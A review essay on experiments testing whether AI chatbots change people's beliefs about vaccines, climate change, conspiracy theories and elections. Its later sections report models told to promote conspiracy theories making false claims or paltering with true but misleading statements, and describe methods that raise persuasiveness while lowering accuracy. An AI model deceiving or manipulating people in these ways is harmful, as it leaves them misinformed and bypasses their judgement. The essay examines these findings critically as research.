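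One group received no message, and another read about 600 words of government health information. The other two groups talked to GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. It wrote in its default style for one group and in messages of no more than three sentences for the other. Parents had to read or chat for at least three minutes. The table shows how much each approach raised intentions to vaccinate compared with no message, in standard deviations.

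| When measured | Official text | Default chatbot | Short-message chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| After 15 days | 0.18 | No clear effect | 0.11 |
| After 45 days | 0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The official text raised intentions by 13.5 points on a 100-point scale at first and by 5.9 points after 45 days. The short-message chatbot initially raised them by about 5 points less. It wrote an average of 373 words to each parent, compared with 821 for the default version, so it may simply have conveyed less information.

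An effect can be detectable in one group and not in another even when the groups hardly differ, so the table alone does not establish that reading has a more lasting effect than chatting. An earlier version of the paper, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), compared the groups with each other after 45 days. The group that read the official text was 5.6 points ahead of the group that used the short-message chatbot, but the researchers reported no clear lead over the group that used the default chatbot.

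No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message. Each group had only about 320 parents, though, so the trial could have missed an effect as large as the rise in recorded vaccinations in China, which would have meant about four more children per group. But parents were also no more likely to click on a link to book an appointment, which takes far less effort than a trip to a clinic. Intentions can be a poor guide to action in politics too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found, in experiments with real petitions, that how much an AI conversation changed people's attitudes did not predict how much it increased signing.

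The minimum reading time probably made the leaflet look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. Neil Sehgal, quoted in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), doubts that every hesitant parent would spend three minutes on a government web page. Parents spent over a minute longer with the default chatbot than with the leaflet, so a chatbot may hold attention better outside a trial. But fewer parents in the chatbot groups finished the session.

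A larger American trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, also compared AI with official information. In October 2025, researchers recruited 7,368 people who had unvaccinated children or no children yet, and whose intention to vaccinate against HPV was below 75 out of 100. GPT-4 Turbo tried to persuade some, others saw a CDC brochure, and a control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. Compared with the control group, the AI raised intentions by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters, and the brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5.

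The AI's lead of about 2 points could easily be due to chance, but the trial doesn't show that the two are equally good either. The 95% intervals, calculated from the reported p-values, run from roughly −1 to 5 points for both sons and daughters. In an earlier trial by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo beat a CDC brochure by 4 points for sons and 3.5 for daughters. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents in that trial had to spend only one minute on the brochure, whereas conversations with the AI averaged twelve minutes.

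The AI and the brochure may also differ in ways that average effects don't show. In the October 2025 trial, the AI was more likely than the brochure to raise someone's intention to vaccinate by over 30 points. A brochure that moves everyone by 8 points has the same average effect as a conversation that moves a quarter of people by 32 points and the rest not at all, but the conversation would probably lead to more vaccinations if small changes rarely lead people to book an appointment. The researchers ran this analysis after the trial, so it needs repeating.

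AI has done better against expert-written information on another health decision, bowel cancer screening. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial with 915 Americans who had never been screened. AI raised their intention to take a stool test by about 13 points, while expert-written materials raised it by 7.5. But a single AI-written message, tailored to the reader's demographic group, did about as well as a chatbot. If the same is true of vaccines, a health agency could get much of the benefit of a chatbot by using AI to write better leaflets.

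### People who distrust vaccines or institutions

In one trial, ChatGPT seemed to do better than a fact sheet. *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* describes an experiment in which 743 vaccine sceptics either read a sheet debunking common myths or had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation reduced confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine by 4.3%. The fact sheet's effects were below 1.9%. A chatbot can respond to the particular worry that keeps someone from getting vaccinated, which a sheet about common myths may not mention.

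Both reduced agreement with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines by just over 6%. Neither had a significant effect on scepticism about vaccines in general, and the effect on intentions to refuse vaccination had weakened after a month.

The conversations did most for people who doubted that the vaccines work and little for those who distrusted institutions. This would be expected if people who distrust institutions, like Bob in the earlier example, discount any evidence from a health agency. The weak effect on this group is a serious limitation when trust in those agencies is falling. Sehgal and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their chatbots depended on trust in public health institutions, but their trial was too small to detect such a pattern.

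A chatbot could also try to build trust by arguing less. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor asks people about their own reasons for and against a change and listens before offering information. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 177 Hong Kong adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. For five weeks, one group took an online course with a chatbot that followed structured dialogues, while the other received weekly links to government websites.

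The chatbot had no significant effect on hesitancy, the main outcome. People who used it reported being more ready to get vaccinated (0.52 SD) and trusting the government's vaccine information more (0.54 SD). These differences are sizeable, but the evidence for them is fragile. Three of the four secondary outcomes were significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The researchers also removed what they call the "30% top outliers" from the analysis, which could change the results considerably.

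Parents who are hesitant about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine may be easier to persuade. In *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent*, 180 American parents either viewed information about MMR and then had a motivational interview with a language model, or did the same with car seat safety as the subject. The MMR group's intention to vaccinate was about 1 point higher on a 7-point scale, equivalent to 17 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers call the car seat group an active control because its format was the same. Since that group received no information about vaccines, the trial can't show whether the AI interview added anything to the briefing.

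### Why the Chinese result looks so different

The simplest explanation is that the trials used different comparison groups. Hou and colleagues compared their chatbot with usual care, while the comparison groups in the other HPV trials were parents who had to pay attention to official text. An official leaflet, with a reminder every four days, might also have increased appointments in China.

The parents also started from different positions. Nearly three-quarters of the Chinese parents were willing to vaccinate before the trial began, and many may only have needed a reminder to book. Sehgal and colleagues recruited parents who mostly did not want the vaccine and had to be persuaded first. The two trials therefore measured different things, so both results could be right.

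Chinese parents had two weeks of access, but the typical parent logged in once and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, so in practice most had little more contact than people given three minutes. The longer period mattered more for giving coordinators time to send reminders and parents time to act. Parents who logged in more than twice were about twice as likely to vaccinate or book as those who logged in less, but they may have been keener from the start.

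Chinese parents had to pay $48 a dose for a domestic vaccine or $183 for the imported one that most preferred, which was scarce, with waits of half a year or longer. These barriers probably help explain why almost half of the chatbot group consulted a health professional but so few girls got vaccinated within two weeks. They probably also made information about prices and bookings more useful than it would be where schools or doctors routinely offer a free vaccine, and the researchers warn that their results may not apply in such places.

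Trust may also have contributed. Class teachers had recruited the parents, and the chatbot drew on information from national health authorities. Leesa Lin, one of the researchers, told DW that parents trusted it particularly when credible health institutions had introduced it. In Lupia's terms, the school's involvement was a cue that the chatbot was reliable. An American parent who has stopped trusting the CDC might avoid a chatbot because the CDC endorsed it. No trial has tested this by giving people the same chatbot under different institutions' names.

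### Accuracy and the age of the models

A chatbot that raised vaccination rates by telling parents falsehoods would leave them worse informed. *Personalized AI Dialogues* used a separate AI model with web search to check all 15,559 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made. The checker gave the claims an average accuracy score of 95.4 out of 100, with a median of 100, and judged 0.4% of them (about 62) medically inaccurate. Even if all 62 had scored zero, they would account for only 0.4 of the 4.6 points missing from the average, so most of the shortfall must come from claims that the checker considered imprecise or partly wrong.

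This result is encouraging, but Kohli and others found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, so the checker may have approved some of GPT-4 Turbo's errors. Web search reduces that risk if the pages it finds are accurate. If the checker caught only one in five inaccurate claims, the true share of such claims would be 2%. A doctor could estimate how many it missed by checking a few hundred randomly chosen claims.

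Checking claims one at a time also can't show what the chatbot left out. A model told to persuade could write at length about cancer, omit sore arms and fainting, and still score 100 on every claim. The omission could mislead readers in much the same way as the true but alarming headline about a doctor's death did.

Human checks have been much smaller. A clinician reviewed 50 of the chatbot responses in Sehgal's trial and found all of them accurate and clinically appropriate. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The sample also came only from responses that another model had rated highly for evidence-based information, so it is weak evidence about the rest. Hou and colleagues had experts verify their chatbot's database, which makes errors less likely but does not guarantee that GPT-4 repeated the information correctly. All these chatbots had a narrow task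 and discussed a well-studied vaccine, so audits of public chatbots are a better guide to what people are told when they ask their own questions.

The trials that name their language model used GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI has since released more capable models, which may be more accurate and persuasive and could outperform a leaflet that GPT-4o only matched. But a better model cannot shorten a six-month wait for a vaccine, and there is no obvious reason why someone who distrusts institutions would trust it more than an older model.

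### Support for vaccine policy

None of these trials reported whether AI conversations changed support for a vaccine policy, such as a school requirement. The nearest measure in Sehgal and colleagues' trial was parents' donations to an immunisation charity, which neither the chatbots nor the official text increased. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 149 American students use ChatGPT to evaluate information about flu vaccination and climate change. They asked about support for climate action, but on vaccines they measured only misconceptions and attitudes to flu vaccination. Misconceptions fell by half a point and attitudes improved by a third of a point on 7-point scales, but the study had no control group.

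Parents who become more willing to vaccinate their children may not become more supportive of a vaccine requirement, since a parent can want the vaccine for her own child and still oppose making it compulsory. Similarly, telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change had almost no effect on support for climate policy.

HPV is also a poor test case for school requirements. Children don't catch it by sitting in the same classroom, so the argument about protecting classmates is much weaker than it is for measles. An exploratory analysis in the earlier version of Sehgal's paper found that parents had stronger intentions to vaccinate after conversations that focused more on protecting the community. If those arguments strengthened parents' intentions, they might also win support for a measles requirement. But the researchers point out that parents already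 inclined to vaccinate may have steered the conversation that way.

AI can change people's opinions about a policy by arguing for it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with GPT-4o shifted British adults' views on political issues, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. A health agency could presumably instruct its chatbot to argue for a school vaccine requirement. The agency would then be campaigning on a question of values as well as informing people about medicine, and parents who oppose the requirement would have good reason to object.

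Researchers at the University of Maryland plan to test an HPV chatbot against a standard CDC pamphlet, first in a national sample of parents and then in Baltimore clinics, according to Maryland Today. A trial like this could also measure support for policy at almost no extra cost by asking parents, before and after they use the chatbot or pamphlet, whether schools should require the measles vaccine. Including adults without children would make the results more useful to legislators, because those adults vote on school requirements too.

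## Trials of AI conversations about climate change

At the end of vaccine trials, researchers usually ask parents about their own child. In climate trials, they have more often asked about public policy as well, because one household can do little about global emissions.

In late 2021 and early 2022, Kaiping Chen and colleagues had more than 3,000 people chat with GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, about climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. The conversations averaged about eight turns. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* reports that the people who most doubted climate science liked the chatbot much less than others did, but moved 6% closer to the supportive end of the scale. Part of that shift may be a statistical artefact, because people with unusually low scores tend to score nearer the average when asked again,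 even if nothing has happened in between. Only a comparison with similar people who chat about something else can separate this artefact from the chatbot's effect.

### Answering a person's own objection

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) compared talking to a language model about climate change with reading a statement of the scientific consensus. Participants first described their main reservation about climate change. Of the 1,947 who had one, 15% thought the causes were natural, 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem and 8% worried about the economic effects of climate policies. Some then discussed their reservation with a language model instructed to address it. The others talked to the model about an unrelated subject, and some of them then read the consensus statement.

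The tailored conversation made people less sure of their reservation, while the consensus statement had no significant effect on it. Both improved general attitudes to climate action, but the conversation improved them more, especially people's willingness to make sacrifices. Between 35% and 40% of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

The consensus statement was a weak comparison for the AI conversations on the main outcome. Someone who accepts the science but fears that a carbon tax will close the local steelworks learns nothing useful from hearing that scientists agree. A leaflet with a paragraph on each common reservation would be a stronger comparison, but it would have to be long, because the three most common reservations accounted for only a third of participants.

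The conversation substantially reduced Republicans' reservations, though less than those of Democrats and independents. Identity-protective reasoning could explain the smaller reduction among Republicans, but if it were very strong, their reservations should hardly have fallen at all. The conversation worked equally well whatever people believed about climate change beforehand.

### Smaller and shorter effects on sceptics

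Matthew Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland got weaker results when they had climate sceptics talk to ChatGPT. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* reports that the effects were small, inconsistent and prone to fade. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects had disappeared after two weeks.

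Czarnek's team mainly measured confidence in the one reservation that the chatbot had just addressed, whereas Hornsey's team mainly measured scepticism in general. Someone who learns that the sun does not explain recent warming may give up that argument and still distrust climate models.

Hornsey's team also used a tougher comparison, a press release summarising a climate science report, which could explain part of the difference in how long the effects lasted. Suppose a conversation moves people 10 points further than irrelevant chat does but only 3 points further than a press release, and 36% of each lead survives. A trial with 2,000 people might still detect the remaining 3.6-point lead over irrelevant chat, but the 1.1-point lead over the press release would look as if the effect had disappeared. The comparison group cannot explain the whole difference, though, because Czarnek's chatbot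 also did better than a relevant text.

Czarnek's sample included people who felt overwhelmed, many of whom presumably accept the science. This could help explain the stronger results, although it fits badly with the finding that prior beliefs made no difference. Length may matter too, since a longer conversation gives people time to raise a second objection. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to short and long conversations to find out how much length matters.

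Hornsey's group has since studied the narrower subject of wind farms. *Evaluating generative AI’s potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,405 people who held negative beliefs about wind farms. After three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, participants agreed less with false claims about wind farms, were less confident in their opposition and were more supportive of policy. Fact-checking found no clear case of the chatbot introducing misinformation. Some effects faded, and the conversations did not always do better than static information.

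The rise in policy support is notable because telling people about the scientific consensus barely changes their support for policies. Perhaps opposition to wind farms depends more directly on particular factual claims. Someone who opposes a local wind farm because she thinks turbines cause illness no longer has that reason to oppose it once she learns that they don't. Accepting climate science doesn't lead as directly to support for a particular policy.

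Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, assigned about 1,200 Americans to a personalised chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or a fixed text about climate change and plastic use. Views on environmentally friendly behaviour barely shifted in any group. Simulated participants, played by language models, changed their answers significantly in the same experiment. A campaign group that tested its chatbot only on simulated voters could badly overestimate its effect on real ones.

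### Rewording headlines for sceptics

Sceptics can also learn from ordinary journalism. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment in which 935 sceptics each read one newspaper article, about either climate change or an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated articles, the climate articles raised readers' sense of urgency by 0.23 standard deviations, but they raised an index that also covered policy support, actions and donations by only 0.07 standard deviations. Many sceptics would not have opened a climate article outside the experiment.

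In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon used a language model, Llama 3, to write headlines for each of 58 articles. The headlines had to be true to the article and not contradict the beliefs of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. The model then chose the headline that conflicted least with those beliefs and assessed whether it was misleading.

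The researchers dropped 11 articles because the new headlines did not change how a separate group of sceptics expected to react. A professional fact-checker then rejected 19 of the other 47 as not relevant or accurate enough. Llama 3 had already judged all 19 not misleading, so a news site that relied on the model to check its own work would have published them.

In the main experiment, 2,000 Americans saw a simulated social media feed, voted headlines up or down, and bookmarked ten articles to read. With the reworded headlines, sceptics upvoted climate articles 11 percentage points more often and bookmarked them 7 points more often. The increase in bookmarks is less certain because it was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed sceptics separately.

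All participants then read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked. Their beliefs moved towards the scientific consensus by 0.8 to 2.7 points out of 100, and the type of headline made no detectable difference to the shift. So the rewording could help only by attracting more readers. If 7 more sceptics in every 100 read an article and each moved by 2.7 points, the average sceptic's belief would rise by about 0.2 points. A news site could repeat this every day, but nobody has tested whether the gains would add up.

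### When accurate tailoring becomes manipulation

One original headline said that climate change is making aircraft turbulence worse and that studying birds could help. The new version said only that birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies. The new headline is accurate, but a sceptic who avoids climate news could open the article without realising it was about climate change.

Another original headline defended climate science by saying that a satellite time-lapse does not disprove sea level rise. Llama 3 changed it to "Experts say satellite images alone cannot detect sea level rise". Someone who reads only the new headline could easily take it as support for climate sceptics. Like the Chicago Tribune's vaccine headline, it can mislead even if it is true.

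Hewitt and colleagues describe several ways AI influence can be harmful. It can favour one political side, lead people away from the truth, or bypass their judgement through deception. Rewording a headline can deceive people about what they are choosing to read, even if every fact stays the same. A reasonable test is whether readers would object if they knew how the publisher had chosen the headline.

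Bago and colleagues found that rewording the headlines did not reduce trust in the articles or make people withdraw their upvotes. But in two of four analyses, it made sceptics relatively more likely to regret bookmarking an article. The researchers suggest that the new headlines led sceptics to more negative or alarmist articles than they would otherwise have chosen, which is a sign that the headlines had left out something these readers wanted to know.

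Editors have always chosen among accurate headlines, and the original headlines suited readers who already worried about the climate. Removing a phrase that puts sceptics off is not dishonest in itself, but it is hard to defend when readers would have used that phrase to decide whether to open the article.

Showing different headlines to different people also makes it hard for readers to see what others have been shown. Bago and colleagues warn that identifying sceptics could involve sensitive data and look like ideological targeting. They suggest that publishers could instead circulate both versions openly. An oil company could use the same method to draw worried readers to accurate but one-sided articles about the cost of wind power. People who would object to that should apply the same standard to headlines that serve climate science.

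Tailoring in a conversation is easier to defend. Czarnek's participants stated their own reservation and could see that the chatbot was answering it.

### People who are already concerned

Remshard and colleagues studied 1,201 Americans in the "Alarmed" category, the most concerned of six groups in a standard classification. People in this group often misjudge which actions reduce emissions most. The researchers assigned about 300 people to each of four conditions: a specialised chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, a web search without AI summaries, or no intervention. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. The specialised one also had a list of actions with their impacts, and details of the user's circumstances so that it would not, for example, recommend a heat pump to someone who rents.

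Participants then ranked 14 actions by how much each reduces emissions. The ranking error in the table is the average number of places by which participants misplaced an action.

| Group | Ranking error | Intention to take high-impact actions (1 to 5) | Support for climate policies (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 | 84.6 |
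| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 | 85.6 |
| Nothing | 4.26 | 3.40 | 85.3 |

The specialised chatbot's users ranked the actions significantly better than people who did nothing or used the ordinary chatbot, but not significantly better than people who searched the web. All four groups did badly. Random ordering would be wrong by about 4.6 places on average, and even the best group did only modestly better. The specialised chatbot had an unusual advantage, because its impact list came from the same study that the researchers used to mark the rankings.

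Remshard and colleagues conclude that web search also improved knowledge, but their evidence doesn't show this. Search users' error was only 0.08 places smaller than that of people who did nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Intentions to take high-impact actions were 0.2 points higher with the specialised chatbot than with web search, or 5 points on a 100-point scale. Better knowledge did not explain the difference. Similarly, in an uncontrolled study by Lu and colleagues, students' support for climate action rose by about 4 points out of 100 after they used ChatGPT, but their misconceptions about climate change did not fall.

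Support for climate policies was almost the same in all four of Remshard's groups, possibly because it was already around 85 out of 100. If a good conversation closed a tenth of the gap between a person's support and 100, it would raise someone who starts at 40 by 6 points, but someone who starts at 85 by only 1.5. The margin of error for the difference between the specialised chatbot and no intervention was about 2.2 points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a rise that small.

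A high starting point may not fully explain the result, because the average participant was still 15 points below the top of the scale. The conversations were also about personal choices such as diet, flights and cars, and knowing how much carbon a skipped flight saves doesn't help a voter decide whether a carbon tax is fair. A trial in which the chatbot discussed the policy itself with undecided voters would be more informative about a referendum.

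### Letters from the future

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) asked American parents about a policy package that combined heavy taxes on coal and oil with large subsidies for renewable and nuclear energy. The package also included higher income tax and lower military spending.

All the parents read about two versions of 2050, one with strong climate action and one without. Some read a neutral report. Others read letters that an AI wrote as if from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child. For the child's letters, the AI used the child's name, age, gender and location.

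The letters made parents feel more empathy for people in 2050 but did not detectably change support for the package. Compared with the report, the stranger's letter changed support by −0.01 on a 7-point scale and the child's letter by −0.05. The margins of error rule out a rise of more than about 3 points out of 100. The letters also had no clear effect on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, though they could have raised the share who donated by up to about 10 percentage points.

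The analysis included only the 1,654 parents who opened both scenarios, and more of them were in the report group (659) than in the stranger's-letter (515) or child's-letter (480) groups. Parents who finished the letters may have cared more about the subject than those who gave up. This difference would tend to make the letters look more effective than they were, so it is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

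Another possible explanation is that the letters' vivid account of success made it seem less realistic. In an exploratory analysis, parents who read the letters thought the better future was less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points on a 7-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. In the 63-country study described earlier, writing a letter to a child did increase policy support, perhaps because writing a letter takes more thought than reading one from a machine.

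### Belief, concern, willingness to pay and policy support

AI has affected four of voters' attitudes to different degrees: acceptance of climate science, worry about climate change, willingness to pay to address it, and support for a particular tax. A voter who has one of these attitudes may not have the next.

Conversations with AI have weakened doubts about climate science, at least for a time. Czarnek's trial provides the strongest evidence, although some of the reservations that the conversations reduced were about costs or helplessness rather than the science.

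There is less evidence that AI increases concern. The letters produced empathy but did not make parents more fearful or more motivated to act. In Bago's experiment, people saw climate change as more of a threat after reading a journalist's article, but the AI headlines did not affect the size of that increase.

People have said they are more willing to make sacrifices after talking to AI, but researchers have not shown that they pay more. The letters did not increase donations or support for higher income tax. ScienceUpFirst's *registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages* describes research on 13,000 Americans in which messages without AI likewise did not change donations, although they changed beliefs.

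Policy support has risen in some trials and not in others. The clearest rise was among wind-farm opponents, whose support started low and whose conversations were about wind farms. In the closest test of a carbon tax, support for heavy taxes on coal was only 0.08 points (stranger's letter) or 0.03 points (child's letter) higher on a 7-point scale among parents who read the AI letters than among parents who read the report. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

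## Trials of AI told to persuade or mislead

In the vaccine and climate trials, chatbots mostly argued for conclusions that scientists accept. A campaign could just as easily tell a chatbot to argue for a false conclusion, or for one side of a question about values. If people respond only to good evidence, true conclusions should have an advantage, because more good evidence supports them. Experiments on conspiracy theories have tested this advantage most directly.

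### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists have thought that people believe conspiracy theories to meet needs that facts can't satisfy, such as the need for a sense of control. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this on 2,190 Americans who each believed such a theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about a neutral subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

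The conversations cut belief by about 20%. Belief fell 17 points more than in the control group in the first study, and 12 points more in the second. In the first study, belief had not recovered after ten days or after two months. Even people who called the theory extremely important to them lowered their belief by about 6 points.

A professional fact-checker rated a sample of 128 claims made by the model and found 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and the conversations did not detectably reduce their belief in it. There were too few of these participants for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the model did not reduce belief in conspiracies regardless of whether they were true.

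GPT-4 Turbo could draw on decades of writing about the Kennedy assassination, but little has been written about an event that has only just happened. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested conversations in the days after two attacks: the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Participants' belief in their own theory fell by about 7 points more than among people who discussed something unrelated, and by about 6 points more than among people who read a list of the known facts, so the list alone had little effect.

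Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and in conversations about the shooting the model used less evidence and more often urged people to wait for it. The conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation. Two months later, people who had discussed the Trump shooting with the model were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. But the Kirk experiment had no detectable effect on belief in theories about a church shooting a few weeks later.

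### Talking people into them

The same method can also be used to promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

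The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o shifted belief by about as much in both directions, so its safeguards made little difference. The table shows the results when each model was told to argue for the theory. A separate AI model with web search judged which claims were false.

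| Model | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds. It did not detectably weaken the arguments against conspiracy theories, which still lowered belief by 11 points. Part of the drop in the misleading effect came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model never made the case for the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations, often because the model started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

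In the remaining conversations, belief still rose by about 8 points. The researchers call the AI's tactic in these conversations paltering, or using true statements to mislead. For example, a chatbot could truthfully tell a parent that the US government runs a compensation fund for vaccine injuries but leave out how rare those injuries are.

GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. That shows a company can build a capable model that resists being used this way, but the other three companies' models mostly complied, and a campaign would pick one of those. Making more false claims did not make a model more persuasive. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did with less than half the share of false claims, although the models also differed in other ways.

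After the conversations, the researchers told participants in the misled groups that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second AI conversation rebutted its claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging, but the conditions were ideal: the correction came within minutes, from a model that had the whole earlier conversation, and went to people who had just learned of the deception. A voter misled by a campaign's chatbot would probably have none of these advantages. The experiments also didn't test whether the corrected beliefs lasted.

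There were some signs that truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the fourth, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the model had argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When it had argued in favour, the share rose by at most 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was clearly more than chance. People may hesitate to publicly repeat a claim they have only just come to believe, which would slow the spread of falsehoods among voters.

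Users' impressions of a chatbot do not reliably show whether it is misleading them. In the first experiment, people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the truthful one's. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, people rated the truthful chatbot's arguments as stronger, by 0.23 SD.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

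Nearly all the theories in those experiments were false, whereas most political questions have accurate evidence on more than one side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is the largest study of AI persuasion on such questions. Its 76,977 UK participants each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a position on that issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added to its effect.

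| Change | Added effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o of the same size, with different further training | 3.5 |
| Selecting the replies most likely to persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the system wrote at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this addition, a small model that anyone can download was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need a leading company's cooperation to get a persuasive chatbot.

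Tailoring messages to individuals, the focus of much of the worry about AI in politics, added least to persuasiveness. The most persuasive conversations were full of checkable claims, and each extra claim went with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Some techniques that psychologists have recommended, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

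Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. A model using it would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation they tested.

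The inaccurate claims may not have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised that model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in ten minutes runs out of well-documented ones and adds inaccurate ones.

The conspiracy experiments changed accuracy much more, and in them accuracy did affect persuasion, but only when the model argued for a false conclusion. A model limited to accurate claims can make few arguments for a false theory but many against it. A campaign about a carbon tax might lose little by being honest, because both sides have accurate evidence. In the *Levers* study, one form of further training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

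### Voters and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade voters before real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The two groups ended up 2.9 points apart on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the gap was about 10 points.

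These figures compare people whom the AI pushed in opposite directions, so the average effect of one conversation was about half as large. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The fairest comparison is with how Americans said they would vote if the election were held that day. Intentions to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after people talked to the pro-Harris AI, and intentions to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked to the pro-Trump AI. About a third of the effect on preferences remained a month later.

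Lin and colleagues also tested whether facts were responsible for the gap between the groups. When they told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland.

The effects were much larger for the ballot measure. About 500 people discussed the 2024 Massachusetts proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked to an AI arguing for the measure supported it by 15 points more than strong opponents in a control group, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Strong supporters who heard the case against it moved about 6 points. Among people whose views were in between, those who heard the case for the measure and those who heard the case against it ended up 23 points apart.

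Voters had strong opinions about Trump long before the experiment, but many had probably never thought about psychedelics law. Participants' views on legalising cannabis, a more familiar question, did not detectably change. If familiarity explains the difference, a chatbot could change opinions most on obscure technical measures, such as the rules for exemptions from a vaccine requirement. Opinions on whether to have a carbon tax at all may be harder to change, because that question is more familiar and more partisan.

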